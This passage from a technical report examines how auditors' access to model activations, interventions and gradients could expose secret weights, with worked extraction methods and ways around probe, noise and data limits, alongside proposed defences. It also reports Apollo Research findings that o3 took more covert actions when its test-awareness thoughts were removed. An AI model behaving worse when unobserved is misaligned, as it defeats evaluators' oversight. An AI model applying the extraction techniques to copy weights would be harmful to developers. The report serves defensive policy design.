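
A data limit based on the size of the full model therefore does not protect a fine-tuned version of an open model. It also does not protect a new version of a secret model if somebody already has the old version and the update was small.

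### Estimates for whole models

Extending the calculation to a whole model means adding up the vectors in every block. In the larger Apertus model, the auditor would export the queries, keys and values, the hidden vector, and the outputs of attention and the feed-forward layer. The head outputs follow from the queries, keys and values, and the residual stream follows from its starting value and the outputs added to it. This comes to 69,632 numbers per block, or 11 megabytes per token over 80 blocks. (The model's non-linear function has a few learned coefficients of its own, which a handful of extra readings would settle.)

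For the two mixture-of-experts models, the table covers only the experts that the router chooses from, which hold about 97% of each model's weights. The estimates assume an even spread of tokens, no safety margin and two bytes per number.

| Model | Weights covered | Minimum tokens | Export of every vector | Size of those weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example layer | 0.54 billion | 32,768 | 3.2 GB | 1.07 GB |
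| Apertus 8B, all blocks | 7.0 billion | 21,504 | 49 GB | 14 GB |
| Apertus 70B, all blocks | 68.5 billion | 43,008 | 479 GB | 137 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, experts | 1.55 trillion | 458,752 | 4.9 TB | 3.1 TB |
| Kimi K3, experts | 2.72 trillion | 200,704 | 5.9 TB | 5.4 TB |

With a 16-fold margin, the export for Apertus 70B grows to 7.7 TB, but the text that produces it is still only about 690,000 tokens. That amount would not seem unusual to a reviewer who looked only at the prompts.

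### How much data ordinary research uses

Activation exports are large even when they aren't meant for reconstruction. One million activation vectors with 10,000 entries each take up 20 GB at two bytes per entry. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) put the packaging around each token of a streamed chatbot reply at about 200 bytes. A single residual vector from Apertus 70B is about 80 times that size, so any limit designed for chat traffic would rule out exporting activations.

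The ordinary use that needs the most data is training sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to describe each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can understand. Researchers often train them on hundreds of millions of vectors, but the amount varies widely. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 5 million tokens for models as large as Llama 3.1 70B, which comes to 82 GB for one read point in that model. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained its comparison autoencoders on 50 million tokens from a model with 2 billion weights, or 230 GB. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) used a billion tokens from a model with 9 billion weights, or 8.2 TB.

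The largest projects use far more data. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) trained autoencoders on 4 to 16 billion tokens each for three of Google's open Gemma 2 models. It saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, hundreds of thousands of times the combined size of the three models' weights. Google DeepMind's announcement of *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the follow-up for Gemma 3, gives a figure of about 110 petabytes.

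Researchers don't always have to store activations. *Llama Scope* (2024) generated them during training and discarded them afterwards, because each token's vector took up 4,096 times as much space as the token. Lieberum and colleagues chose to store theirs because they wanted to retrain with different settings, and they found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them. An auditor who asks to keep a large archive may have the same reason.

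### What the read points add

Researchers also differ in which activations they read. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) trained autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen models using the residual stream alone. No amount of this data would give an outsider both the input and the output of any matrix inside a block, but it could help to train substitute blocks.

Lieberum and colleagues read three vectors in each block: the head outputs before W_O, the output of the feed-forward layer, and the residual stream at the end of the block. In a model like Llama, these vectors would be enough to recover W_O. The head outputs are the input to W_O, and the auditor can compute its output by subtracting the feed-forward output and the previous block's residual stream from the current block's residual stream. Gemma 2 normalises the output of W_O before adding it, which hides one scale factor per token. This makes recovery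 harder, but each token still supplies thousands of equations and adds only one unknown.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) went further by training transcoders for every layer of five models. A transcoder learns to reproduce what a feed-forward layer does in a form that is easier to interpret, so it is in a sense a rough substitute for the layer. Training one requires the input and output of the whole layer, the same data needed to train a substitute.

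### What token limits and data limits can separate

A token limit works well only if it is very low. In Apertus 70B, every matrix except W_down has 8,192 inputs, so an auditor with 10,000 tokens has more than the minimum needed to recover 59% of the weights in the blocks. Protecting all the matrices would require a limit below 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words, and even small probe experiments use more text than that. The limit can be higher for a mixture-of-experts model because each expert processes only some of the tokens. With 100,000 tokens, an average expert in V4-Pro receives about 1,560 of the 7,168 inputs needed. That protects most of the model's weights, though an auditor could still choose text that sends more tokens to a few experts.

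A limit on exported data can allow probes while preventing reconstruction of a whole model. Compressing 3,000 transcripts to 256 numbers each, as in the lie-detection experiments described earlier, produces about 1.5 MB per layer. Reconstructing the blocks of Apertus 70B would take at least about 91 GB if the auditor has no similar model to start from. A 1 GB limit would therefore allow the probes and prevent full reconstruction, but it would still allow enough data to reconstruct one or two matrices.

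Sparse autoencoders are harder to fit within a limit on exported data. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 70B, the autoencoder in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* has 32,768 directions, and its two matrices contain 537 million numbers, exactly as many as the example layer. Exporting the trained autoencoder therefore uses as much data as exporting a layer, even if all the training takes place on the developer's servers.

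Very large models give the developer more room here, because the data for one read point grows with the model's width, while the weights grow with the width squared and the number of layers and experts. Five million residual vectors from V4-Pro take 72 GB, while its experts take at least about 2 TB if stored in 16 bits. A billion vectors take 14 TB, at which point the comparison no longer helps.

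In Apertus 70B, an 82 GB export could be five million residual vectors from one middle layer, which is a modest amount for training an autoencoder and would not allow a regression for any weight matrix. The same 82 GB could also hold the input, hidden vector and output of 16 feed-forward layers for 43,008 tokens each, the minimum needed to solve for their 11 billion weights. Because the two exports are the same size, a reviewer has to look at the read points to tell them apart.

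## Comparing read-only access, interventions and possession of the weights

The estimates above assume that the auditor only records the vectors that text produces. An auditor with intervention access can also choose the input vectors. This makes reconstruction easier and more exact, but how much easier depends on what the auditor may write, where they may write it, and what they can read afterwards.

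### Reading out a matrix column by column

The layer in the earlier example has (2, −1) as its first row of weights. If the auditor overwrites its input with (1, 0), the first output is 2. With (0, 1), it is −1. As in Kim and Lee's attack on encrypted inference, an input with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, called a basis vector, makes the output of y = Wx equal to column j of W. When the auditor runs every basis vector, the design matrix is the identity matrix, which has full rank and a condition number of 1, so the auditor doesn't need to solve a system of equations. If the layer has a bias, one extra run with an input of all zeros reveals it.

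Setting a layer's input to a basis vector also gives more precise readings than running ordinary text. With ordinary text, each output is a rounded sum of thousands of products, so small weights take many tokens to estimate accurately. A basis vector leaves only one non-zero term in the sum, the weight multiplied by 1. If the layer has no bias and stores its weights and outputs in the same format, each output therefore equals the stored weight exactly, however small.

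An auditor who can choose the input vectors no longer needs a safety margin of extra vectors or depends on text to produce them. The auditor can activate a neuron that stays at zero on all their prompts, or send vectors to an expert that the router rarely selects. They still need at least one vector for each input dimension, and the minimum amount of exported data stays the same.

Writing basis vectors into a matrix's input also takes very few prompts, because each token can carry a different vector. Llama 3 8B accepts 8,192 tokens at a time, and its W_down matrices have 14,336 inputs, so two prompts of 7,168 tokens can cover every basis vector. Once a matrix's input is overwritten, its output no longer depends on anything earlier in the model, so the same two prompts can serve all 32 blocks. An auditor who could write to every matrix's input and read every output could copy all the blocks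 this way by exporting about 14 GB.

### Chosen vectors in attention

In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) study a single attention head that returns one number. The head has a score matrix, which combines the query and key weights, and a vector v, which combines the value and output weights. Attention is non-linear in general, but the head is linear when the input is a single token, as explained earlier. Its output is then the dot product of the token with v, so querying the head with each basis vector gives v one entry at a time.

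The attacker can then recover the score matrix using inputs of two tokens. Suppose v is (2, 1) and the first entry of the score matrix is 0.5. The attacker sends the tokens (2, 0) and (1, 0), and the head computes its output for the second. The scores are 1 and 0.5, so softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.622. The tokens' values are 4 and 2, so the output is 3.245. Because the attacker already knows v, they can calculate the weight of 0.622 from this output. The logarithm of 0.622/0.378 is 0.5, which is the matrix entry. Recovering the whole head takes d² + d queries for vectors of length d. Bhattamishra and colleagues contrast this with learning from random examples, where comparable guarantees need strong assumptions about the data or the training.

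With several heads, the output is a sum, and different sets of heads can produce the same sum. In *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, Kim and Kim (2026) recover everything that the output does determine. They send one altered token followed by m copies of another and vary m. Each head contributes a fraction of the form cr/(m + r), with its own c and r, and 2H values of m are enough to separate H heads. The full attack takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or about 28 million for an attention layer with GPT-2's 12 heads and width of 768. The attack assumes exact outputs, because small errors in the outputs can cause errors many times larger in the weights. Kim and Kim show that having distinct heads does not guarantee any general limit on how many times larger.

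Reading more of the network reduces the number of queries far more. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) prove that an attacker who can read the output of each layer in a stack of attention layers can identify every layer's function from d(2H + 1) + 1 well-chosen inputs, or 19,201 for GPT-2's dimensions. Each input returns a whole vector for every token, whereas Kim and Kim's attacker sees one number. The proof leaves out normalisation and feed-forward layers.

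Sarangi and colleagues also separate the effect of reading activations from that of writing to them. For simple feed-forward networks with smooth activation functions, almost any large enough set of inputs suffices to recover the weights. An attacker who sees only the final output may need about twice as many inputs as the network has parameters, while one who reads every hidden layer needs just over the largest width. For a network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and 10 outputs, 203,541 inputs suffice in the first case and 785 in the second. Most of the reduction in inputs compared with black-box extraction therefore comes from reading. Writing mainly adds precision and lets the attacker reach activation directions that text inputs miss.

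### Small changes around a point

Sometimes the auditor can write before a non-linear block and read after it, but cannot read anything in between. They can still measure how the block responds to small changes. If F is the block and e_j a basis vector, then

(F(x + εe_j) − F(x)) / ε

approximates column j of the block's derivative at x when ε is small. For a feed-forward layer with ReLU, the derivative is the product of W_down and the expanding matrix, restricted to the neurons that are switched on at x. It shows their combined effect but not the separate matrices. To pull them apart, the auditor has to compare derivatives at different points, as the cryptanalytic attacks described earlier do.

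Rounding limits the accuracy of finite-difference derivative estimates. A large step adds error from the block's curvature, and a small one magnifies rounding errors. If the output is near 1 and has a second derivative of 1, the best step leaves an error of up to about 0.12 in bfloat16 and 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic. Sending basis vectors straight into a linear layer avoids the problem, because the layer has no curvature and the auditor can use an arbitrarily large step.

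It also matters where in the network the auditor writes. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) uses chosen inputs and derivatives to recover networks with polynomial activation functions one layer at a time. The attacker must reach each deep layer through the layers already recovered, and the error the method can tolerate in them shrinks rapidly with depth. An auditor who can write directly into the middle of a network does not need to recover the earlier layers.

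An auditor can get the same information from gradients, without changing any activation. If they may define a loss function on internal activations, they can choose the first output of a matrix as the "loss" and ask for its gradient with respect to the matrix's input. For the example layer, this gradient is (2, −1), the whole first row of the matrix. Repeating this for every output gives the whole matrix, so an interface that returns such gradients reveals as much as one that accepts basis vectors.

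### How much weaker restricted interventions are

Normalisation changes the residual stream before it enters the next matrix, but in Llama this is a small obstacle for an auditor who can overwrite only the residual stream. A basis vector with 4,096 entries has a root mean square of 1/64, so normalisation multiplies it by 64 and then by the gain for its non-zero entry. The next matrix outputs the corresponding column multiplied by both. The auditor can divide by 64 and leave the gain in, because a working copy needs only the product of the gain and the column. Normalisation is a bigger obstacle to the attacks on non-linear blocks described earlier, because some of them need inputs of different sizes.

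Most audit experiments don't need arbitrary writes. The usual alternatives are ablation, patching and steering, which differ in how many new input directions they make available.

Ablation can isolate a neuron's outgoing weights. If a neuron's value is 0.5 and zeroing it changes the feed-forward layer's output by (−1, 2), the neuron's column in W_down is (2, −4). An auditor who can read the neuron values and the layer's output can repeat this for each neuron, even when some neurons always rise and fall together. Zeroing all the neurons except one gives an even cleaner reading. Ablation can't reveal the column of a neuron that no text activates.

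Patching copies an activation from one prompt's run into another's. If the auditor can patch only whole vectors, every input to the next matrix is one that some text produces, so the auditor learns nothing new about that matrix. Patching single neurons or heads creates mixtures that no text produces. Changing one neuron while the others stay fixed isolates that neuron's column of the matrix, as ablation does.

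Steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. In a 4,096-dimensional stream, ten fixed vectors add at most ten directions to those that text already covers. But if the auditor can upload any vector, steering amounts to arbitrary write access. For a linear layer, subtracting the output without the vector from the output with it gives the layer's response to the vector by itself.

A general research tool may offer all of these at once. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a system in which researchers write an experiment on their own computer and send it to a server, which runs the model and returns the results. In one example, activating three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth". Researchers don't have to download the weights to do this, though Llama's weights are public. A developer who offered the same freedom on a secret model would be allowing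 arbitrary reads and writes.

One possible defence is to accept only vectors that real text could have produced. In *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference*, Rathee, Li and colleagues (2024) propose encrypted inference in which the customer runs a model's public lower layers and submits the resulting vector to the private upper layers. A dishonest customer could submit a vector that matches no text, so they suggest requiring proof that it came from real tokens. Such a rule would in effect limit an auditor to read-only access, and it would block ablation and steering, which deliberately create states that the text did not produce.

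### Writing without reading

A developer might let auditors change activations but show them only the model's final answer. Two attacks on encrypted inference test this kind of access. In the systems they target, each intermediate value is the sum of two parts, one held by the customer and the other by the server. The customer can't see the value but can shift it by changing their own part.

In *Muse*, Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues use such shifts to cancel ReLU. A value of −1.2 would normally become 0. If the customer adds 5 beforehand, ReLU leaves the resulting 3.8 unchanged, and subtracting 5 afterwards gives −1.2 again. With every ReLU cancelled, the network is a linear system that the customer can solve from its final scores. They report that this takes 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best black-box attack and works on much deeper networks. The same method would nearly cancel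 GELU or SiLU, which are almost straight lines for large inputs. It would work badly in bfloat16, where values near 20 are 0.125 apart, because adding such a large number would round away most of the original value's precision.

In *SEEK*, Chen and Fan (2022) recover a neuron's value by modifying activations and observing only the predicted class. They find an input so close to the boundary between two classes that the slightest change can flip the prediction, then add a growing shift to one neuron just before ReLU. If the neuron's value is −1.2, the predicted class changes only when the shift passes 1.2, which reveals the value. For a positive value, they subtract a shift before ReLU and add it back afterwards, which has no effect until the shift exceeds the value.

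At 50 queries per parameter, slightly more than the attack needed on the image classifier mentioned earlier, reconstructing Llama 3 8B would take about 400 billion queries. The method also depends on ReLU being exactly flat below zero, which GELU and SiLU are not. Hiding the activations therefore makes reconstruction much slower, and it has not been shown to work on today's language models under that restriction.

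### What possession adds

Anyone who holds the weights can compute any activation or gradient, so possession includes everything the other forms of access offer. Its main advantage is independence from the developer. The holder can run and retrain the model where nobody logs the prompts, share copies, and keep using the model after the contract ends.

An auditor who works through an interface depends on the developer for every run. The developer can record each request, cap the volume and close the account. Charnock and colleagues note that companies in other industries give auditors temporary accounts that expire automatically. An auditor could still misuse an open account. They give the example of a malicious evaluator who gets help with a cyberattack from a version of the model without safety training. An evaluator with write access could similarly suppress a refusal. In either case, the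 developer can detect the misuse and stop it.

Closing an auditor's account does not retrieve data the auditor has already exported. If that data includes accurate inputs and outputs for every matrix, someone can solve for the weights months later. That person then has most or all of the advantages of possessing the weights, depending on how accurate the copy is.

Chen and Fan distinguish four goals of extraction: recovering every parameter exactly, building a copy with identical outputs (functional equivalence), matching the outputs on most inputs of a given kind, and performing the task as well as the original. Functional equivalence gives a thief nearly everything, because the copy runs offline, can be trained further and has the same abilities as the original, even if its neurons are in a different order.

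Exact recovery adds a few conveniences. With an exact copy, the thief can use a leaked update to the developer's weight file, or steering vectors made for the original, without converting them first, as a reordered or rotated copy would require. An exact copy also has the same digital fingerprint as the original file, which could help an auditor prove which model they tested or a developer prove theft.

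A usable approximation can also run offline, without monitoring or safeguards, and further training can repair much of the damage, as it did for the recovered copy of GPT-2. The approximation's errors are largest on kinds of text that were scarce in the recordings, so it may lack a rare skill that the thief wanted. It is also poor evidence about the original model, because a dangerous behaviour may appear in one but not the other.

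Testing cannot always show which kind of copy someone has. Sarangi and colleagues prove that for any finite set of test inputs, two different ReLU networks can agree on all of them, because a network's output can have a narrow spike between the test inputs. Confidence that a copy is equivalent therefore has to come partly from how the weights were recovered.

### Which audits need which access

Many analyses need only read access. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists sparse autoencoders and semantic entropy probes; the probes estimate from a model's activations how likely it is to be making something up. These methods can show that a model carries certain information, such as whether it is in a test, but not that the information affects what the model does.

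An auditor has to intervene on a model's activations to test how they affect its behaviour. With steering vectors, an auditor can strengthen or weaken a concept and measure the change in behaviour. Causal mediation analysis traces the path by which part of a model influences its output, and researchers have used it to study gender bias in small language models. In causal scrubbing, the auditor replaces activations that should be irrelevant if the auditor's explanation of the model is right, then checks that the behaviour stays the same. Concept erasure removes a feature such as gender from the activations to test whether the model was relying on it.

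Auditors can use gradients to find which parts of an input drove a decision and to search for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Patching thousands of components one by one takes thousands of runs, but attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. An auditor who wants to know whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it may need to fine-tune the model, which changes the weights. The developer can run all of this on its own servers, and Charnock and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure service already lets customers fine-tune GPT-4o without receiving its weights.

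Few analyses therefore require possession of the weights, since even a direct study of the weight matrices can run on the developer's machines. Possession matters more for an auditor's independence. An auditor who holds the weights can be sure that every test uses the same model, repeat old experiments after the developer retires it, and keep their methods private from the developer.

Published rankings of audit methods seldom separate reading activations from changing them, which adds to the confusion over access labels described earlier. Tlaie and Farrell, for instance, group sparse autoencoders with steering vectors as methods that need access to single layers.

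### Apollo Research's case for deeper access

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager recommended a core set of features for research interfaces, including output scores, stable model versions and fine-tuning. The set did not include activations. They found that most evaluations at the time studied only behaviour and could be done by sampling the model's answers.

Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluating outputs alone is no longer enough because of evaluation awareness, which more capable models may also be better at hiding. Apollo wants evaluators to assume that this awareness is always present and affects every result based only on outputs.

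Apollo's strongest evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the model's written reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo also cites Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, in which suppressing internal representations of test awareness somewhat increased certain kinds of misbehaviour. In another Anthropic analysis, written descriptions of activations showed signs of test awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned a test.

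These results support giving evaluators different kinds of access. The o3 experiment changed text, so it supports letting evaluators read and edit a model's reasoning, not giving them access to activations. Producing the written descriptions requires reading activations. Anthropic's suppression experiments require steering, and it is unclear how much of the extra misbehaviour occurred because the model no longer suspected a test and how much because steering disturbed its internals. Comparing the effect with that of random vectors of the same size would help separate the two causes. None of these results required an outsider to hold the weights.

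Apollo's requests reflect this. It asks for, at minimum, raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions of the model with weaker safeguards, the relevant tools and intermediate activations. It also wants steerable endpoints, which let an evaluator reduce the model's test awareness using a method the developer has already built. Such an endpoint reveals almost nothing about the weights if it offers a few fixed vectors and returns only text. However, the evaluator has to trust that the developer's vector works, and checking that may require access to activations.

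Apollo makes the broadest request, asking that outside evaluators receive access equivalent to that of the company's own staff unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that in-house evaluators should have activations, gradients and output scores where appropriate. Equivalent access could therefore include gradients, which can reveal a matrix row by row. Apollo considers deeper access compatible with protecting the model and suggests isolated environments, but it leaves the technical details to later research and does not discuss which read points would expose the weights.

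| Access | Audit uses | Reconstruction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Text and output scores | Tests of behaviour | Part of the output matrix; the rest is very hard |
| Probe scores from the developer's server | Detecting known properties, such as lying | Very low |
| Reads of the residual stream at one middle layer | Probes, sparse autoencoders, written descriptions | No matrix by regression |
| Reads on both sides of every matrix | Transcoders, tracing computations through the model | All the weights, given enough varied text |
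| A few fixed steering vectors; text output only | Repeating tests with test awareness turned down | Very low |
| Ablation and patching; text output only | Finding which parts cause a behaviour | Low; no known practical method for a large language model |
| Ablation or patching of single neurons, with reads of the neurons and the layer's output | The same, with a view of the internal effects | High for W_down, with fewer problems than regression on text |
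| Arbitrary writes; final output only | Custom steering, attacks on internal states | Shown for ReLU image classifiers; unproven for today's language models |
| Arbitrary writes and reads at every matrix | Almost any experiment on activations | Exact weights, from as few vectors as a matrix has inputs |
| Gradients of any internal value the auditor chooses | Attribution, searching for backdoors | Exact weights, one row at a time |
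| Fine-tuning on the developer's server; text output only | Bringing out hidden abilities | Low |
| Possession of the weights | All of the above, without the developer's involvement | Nothing left to reconstruct |

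## Setting limits on activation access and testing whether they hold

A developer can limit which vectors an auditor reads, in what form, how many leave the server, and where the auditor's code runs. Leaving out a read point removes equations for the weights that more data cannot replace. Most other limits only make the equations noisier or slower to collect, so a reviewer should decide on the read points first.

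### Read points on one side of a matrix

The basic rule is that no auditor should be able to obtain both the input and the output of the same matrix. The reviewer lists every vector the auditor may read, adds those the auditor could calculate by subtraction or from public formulas, and checks each of the model's matrices against the list.

The rule barely restricts the use of a probe or a sparse autoencoder at one middle layer. It also allows access to the data for transcoders, which need only the input and output of a whole feed-forward layer. But it prevents auditors from following a computation from the residual stream into individual neurons and back.

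A tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, introduced on the page *vLLM-Lens*, already reads only the residual stream. The tool ran a full evaluation on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in about four and a half minutes. According to the page, coding agents can add other read points fairly easily, so the server has to enforce the limit.

An auditor who reads the residual stream on both sides of a block can still train a substitute for that block. Auditors' recordings can also be combined. Suppose one auditor reads the neuron values in block 40, and another reads the residual stream before and after that block's feed-forward layer. Neither can solve for W_down from their own recording. But if both ran the same public benchmark, the model computed the same vectors for both, up to small numerical differences, so anyone who obtains the two recordings can match them token by token and solve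 for W_down. The developer therefore needs one list of read points per model, covering every outsider who has ever had access.

### Scores and statistics instead of vectors

The developer can keep the vectors and return only the results of the auditor's calculations, such as a probe's score for each conversation. A small, fixed set of probes reveals almost nothing about the weights. But the auditor can't do exploratory work, such as examining the activations to find out why a probe fails on a new kind of lie.

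This protection weakens if the auditor can keep choosing new probes. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a number and adds up the results. Suppose the hidden activation is (3, −1). A probe with weights (1, 1) returns 2, and one with weights (1, −1) returns 4. Adding the two scores and halving gives 3, and subtracting the second from the first and halving gives −1. With d linearly independent probes on the same token, the auditor can recover all d entries of its activation.

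Returning only yes or no slows this down but does not stop it. If an entry lies between −8 and 8, the auditor can ask whether it is above 0 and then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 4 or above −4. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow the entry to an interval about 0.016 wide. If the auditor had to fix all the questions in advance, the same precision would take about a thousand.

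Averages have a similar weakness, because an auditor can work out a single token's vector from two of them. In most language models, adding text to the end of a prompt leaves the earlier tokens' vectors unchanged. If one entry of the vectors averages 1.5 over the first two tokens and 2 over the first three, its value at the third token is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 3. Requiring every average to cover at least 100 tokens doesn't prevent this, because the auditor can do the same calculation with averages over 100 and 101 tokens.

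Trained probes need particular care because they can reveal both weights and activations. If auditors may use internal values as training targets, they can request a linear probe that predicts one output of a weight matrix W from its input, and the probe's weights will be the corresponding row of W. Labels should therefore come from outside the model, such as a person's judgement of whether a reply is a lie. Even then, an auditor who trains enough probes can recover the activations. If a least-squares probe is trained with the label 1 for one token and 0 for all the others, its weights are one column of the pseudo-inverse of the activation matrix X. Repeating this for every token gives the whole pseudo-inverse, which determines X.

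All these methods are slow when the server returns one number at a time. Collecting the minimum data for one W_down matrix in Llama 3 8B would take about 264 million exact scores, while a study of 3,000 conversations with one probe needs 3,000 scores. The developer can therefore allow some freedom in choosing probes, as long as it counts every number the server returns and keeps the trained probes' weights on the server.

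### Fewer dimensions, fewer digits and added noise

If the auditor needs vectors, the developer can shorten them by multiplying them by a fixed matrix, called a projection, which hides part of each input. In the earlier example, the row of weights was (2, −1). If the auditor sees only the first input, and the two inputs vary independently around zero, regression gives the correct weight of 2 for the first input and treats the effect of the second as noise. If the inputs are always equal, regression gives 1, the sum of the two weights.

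Projecting activations onto their strongest directions works well for probes, but it also keeps the directions most useful for building an approximate copy of the model. An audit that relies on the projection may miss a behaviour that shows up only in a weak direction.

Changing the projection between sessions can let an auditor recover the full activation vector. Projecting a vector from 4,096 entries down to 256 loses information, but 16 independent projections of the same vector determine it fully. The auditor can collect them by running the same prompts in each session. The developer should therefore use one projection for everyone who reads that vector, for as long as the model is in use.

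Each binary digit that the developer rounds off a layer's outputs doubles the rounding error and quadruples the number of tokens the auditor needs for the same accuracy. In the earlier example, a layer with 4,096 inputs needed about 30,000 tokens for nearly exact weights. Dropping four digits would raise this to about 7.7 million. Each number would take up a quarter less space, but the total export would still be 192 times as large, so rounding works best together with a data limit.

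Random noise has the same effect, and the developer can make it much larger. Suppose the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to that layer's outputs, which are between 1 and 2. Averaging over 1,000 tokens reduces the noise to about 3% of its original size. Recovering weights as accurately as before would take almost 200,000 times as many tokens, or about six billion. An approximate copy takes far fewer. By the noise formula, the typical error in a weight falls to 0.002 after 250,000 tokens, which is a tenth of a weight of 0.02. Noise on this scale therefore prevents exact recovery but might not prevent a usable copy.

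If the developer calculates the noise at each token from a secret key and the text up to that token, the same text always gets the same noise, so auditors can't average it out by repeating a prompt. They can still average it out by running a regression on different prompts. Taking the noise from a small stored set of vectors is worse, because an attacker can learn the set and remove the noise, as happened in the system described earlier. Shuffling the entries also fails, because attackers can match them up again.

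### Limits that count everyone together

Limits on tokens and egress close some of these gaps, provided they apply to the total across all accounts and sessions. XᵀX and XᵀY are sums over tokens, so ten people who each record a tenth of the tokens can add their results and get the same matrices as one person who recorded them all.

Reconstructing the blocks of Apertus 70B takes at least about 91 GB of exported data. Collecting that much would take more than seven years if all outsiders shared a limit of 1 GB a month, but less than five months if 20 accounts could each export 1 GB a month. The monthly limit also needs to be paired with a lifetime limit, which should carry over to new versions that keep most of the old weights.

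Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, suggests setting the bandwidth so low relative to the model's size that theft would take all users' combined allowance for many months or years, giving a watchful provider time to notice. The argument depends on users doing most of their work on the server and downloading very little. A shared limit also makes auditors compete, because one team's sparse autoencoder could use up another team's allowance.

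The count of released data has to be reliable when many requests arrive at once. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), an individual's proposal in the draft series published by the internet's standards body, describes a system that holds back each result until it has checked it against a protected record of what has already left. The system reserves part of the remaining allowance before releasing the result, so two simultaneous requests can't both use the last gigabyte. The design also prevents anyone from resetting the record by restoring an old copy. The proposal is not an agreed standard, and even with a correct count, the developer still has to work out where to set the limit.

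### Running the auditor's code beside the model

An auditor who can run calculations on the server has less reason to export data. Tools for this include NNsight, a programming library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs large models for researchers.

The researcher writes Python code that specifies a prompt and the steps to run at particular layers, such as reading a vector, replacing it or calculating a gradient. NNsight simulates the model without any data and builds a graph, a list of the model's steps with the researcher's steps inserted between them. It sends the graph to NDIF, which schedules it alongside other users' requests, runs it on the real model and returns the results the code marked to be saved. To test a probe, for instance, a researcher could compute its accuracy on the server and save only that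 number.

The researcher could also save every activation, which is harmless for the open models NDIF serves. Bau sees the same approach as a future basis for auditing secret models. For such an audit, the model's developer would have to decide which values submitted code may save and which operations it may use. PyTorch, the library that NNsight extends, stores each layer's weights with the layer, so the developer would also have to stop the code from reading them directly.

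One way to limit activation access is to approve code before it runs. Casper and colleagues describe a "flexible query API", in which auditors develop their tests on a mock model they can fully access, then submit the finished code to run on the real one. This slows exploration, because a surprising result may require new code and another review. A reviewer can also miss data hidden in the output. A 64-bit score can hold four 16-bit weights, so code that appears to return a probe score for each of 3,000 conversations could leak 12,000 weights. That is a tiny part of a large model, and rounding the scores to two decimal places would remove most of the space for hidden data.

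Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about whether interpretability can work without showing the underlying values. One who thought it could gave the example of causal tracing, in which the researcher corrupts the input, restores the original activations one layer and token at a time, and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. The output is one number for each layer and token. Another interviewee expected any such interface to reveal the model's architecture.

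Both can be right, because a causal-tracing map of 80 layers and 20 tokens contains only 1,600 numbers, far too few to reconstruct a matrix, but still reveals that the model has 80 layers. A developer can hide the layer count by relabeling or merging layers, but this makes the map less useful. Another interviewee said that interpretability research at the time required full access to the code and could not yet be done through an interface. NNsight has since made many such experiments possible remotely, but it does not hide the activation values.

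### What a secure enclave adds

A secure enclave is a computing environment whose memory the hardware encrypts, so even the company running the machine can't read it. The hardware also signs a digital fingerprint of the software inside, which lets outsiders check that the enclave is running the code they agreed to. This check is called attestation.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, the proposal presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds enclaves to the two safeguards mentioned earlier: an interface that returns analytical signals without the raw parameters, and a pipeline that controls outgoing data. The developer could choose among three arrangements that divide trust differently between the parties.

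The proposal's abstract describes a formal threat model (a definition of the attackers and what they can do) and an analysis of the remaining risks, but it states no theorem on how much of a model an auditor could reconstruct. By the counting argument, any proof that exact recovery is impossible would have to assume that the pipeline counts every bit that leaves, including bits hidden in timings and error messages, and that the auditor has no similar model to start from. Such a proof would not show whether a partial copy could be useful. According to the abstract, the enclave technology is ready for production, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

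Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tested activation capture inside an enclave. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that Pour Demain ran vLLM-Lens on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight GPUs. The run was 33.4% slower inside the enclave than outside it. Without activation capture, the slowdown was 6.7%. The account was written for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave platform.

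Most of the difference comes from how the processors communicate. Generating a token takes hundreds of instructions, which the software normally records once and replays with a single command. The capture tool can't copy activations during a replay, so the main processor has to send each instruction to the graphics processor separately, and the enclave adds a delay each time by encrypting that traffic. Timings for another model separate the effect of encryption from the effect of sending instructions individually.

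| How the model ran | Outside the enclave | Inside the enclave | Slowdown from the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed instructions, no capture | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Separate instructions, no capture | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Separate instructions, with capture | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

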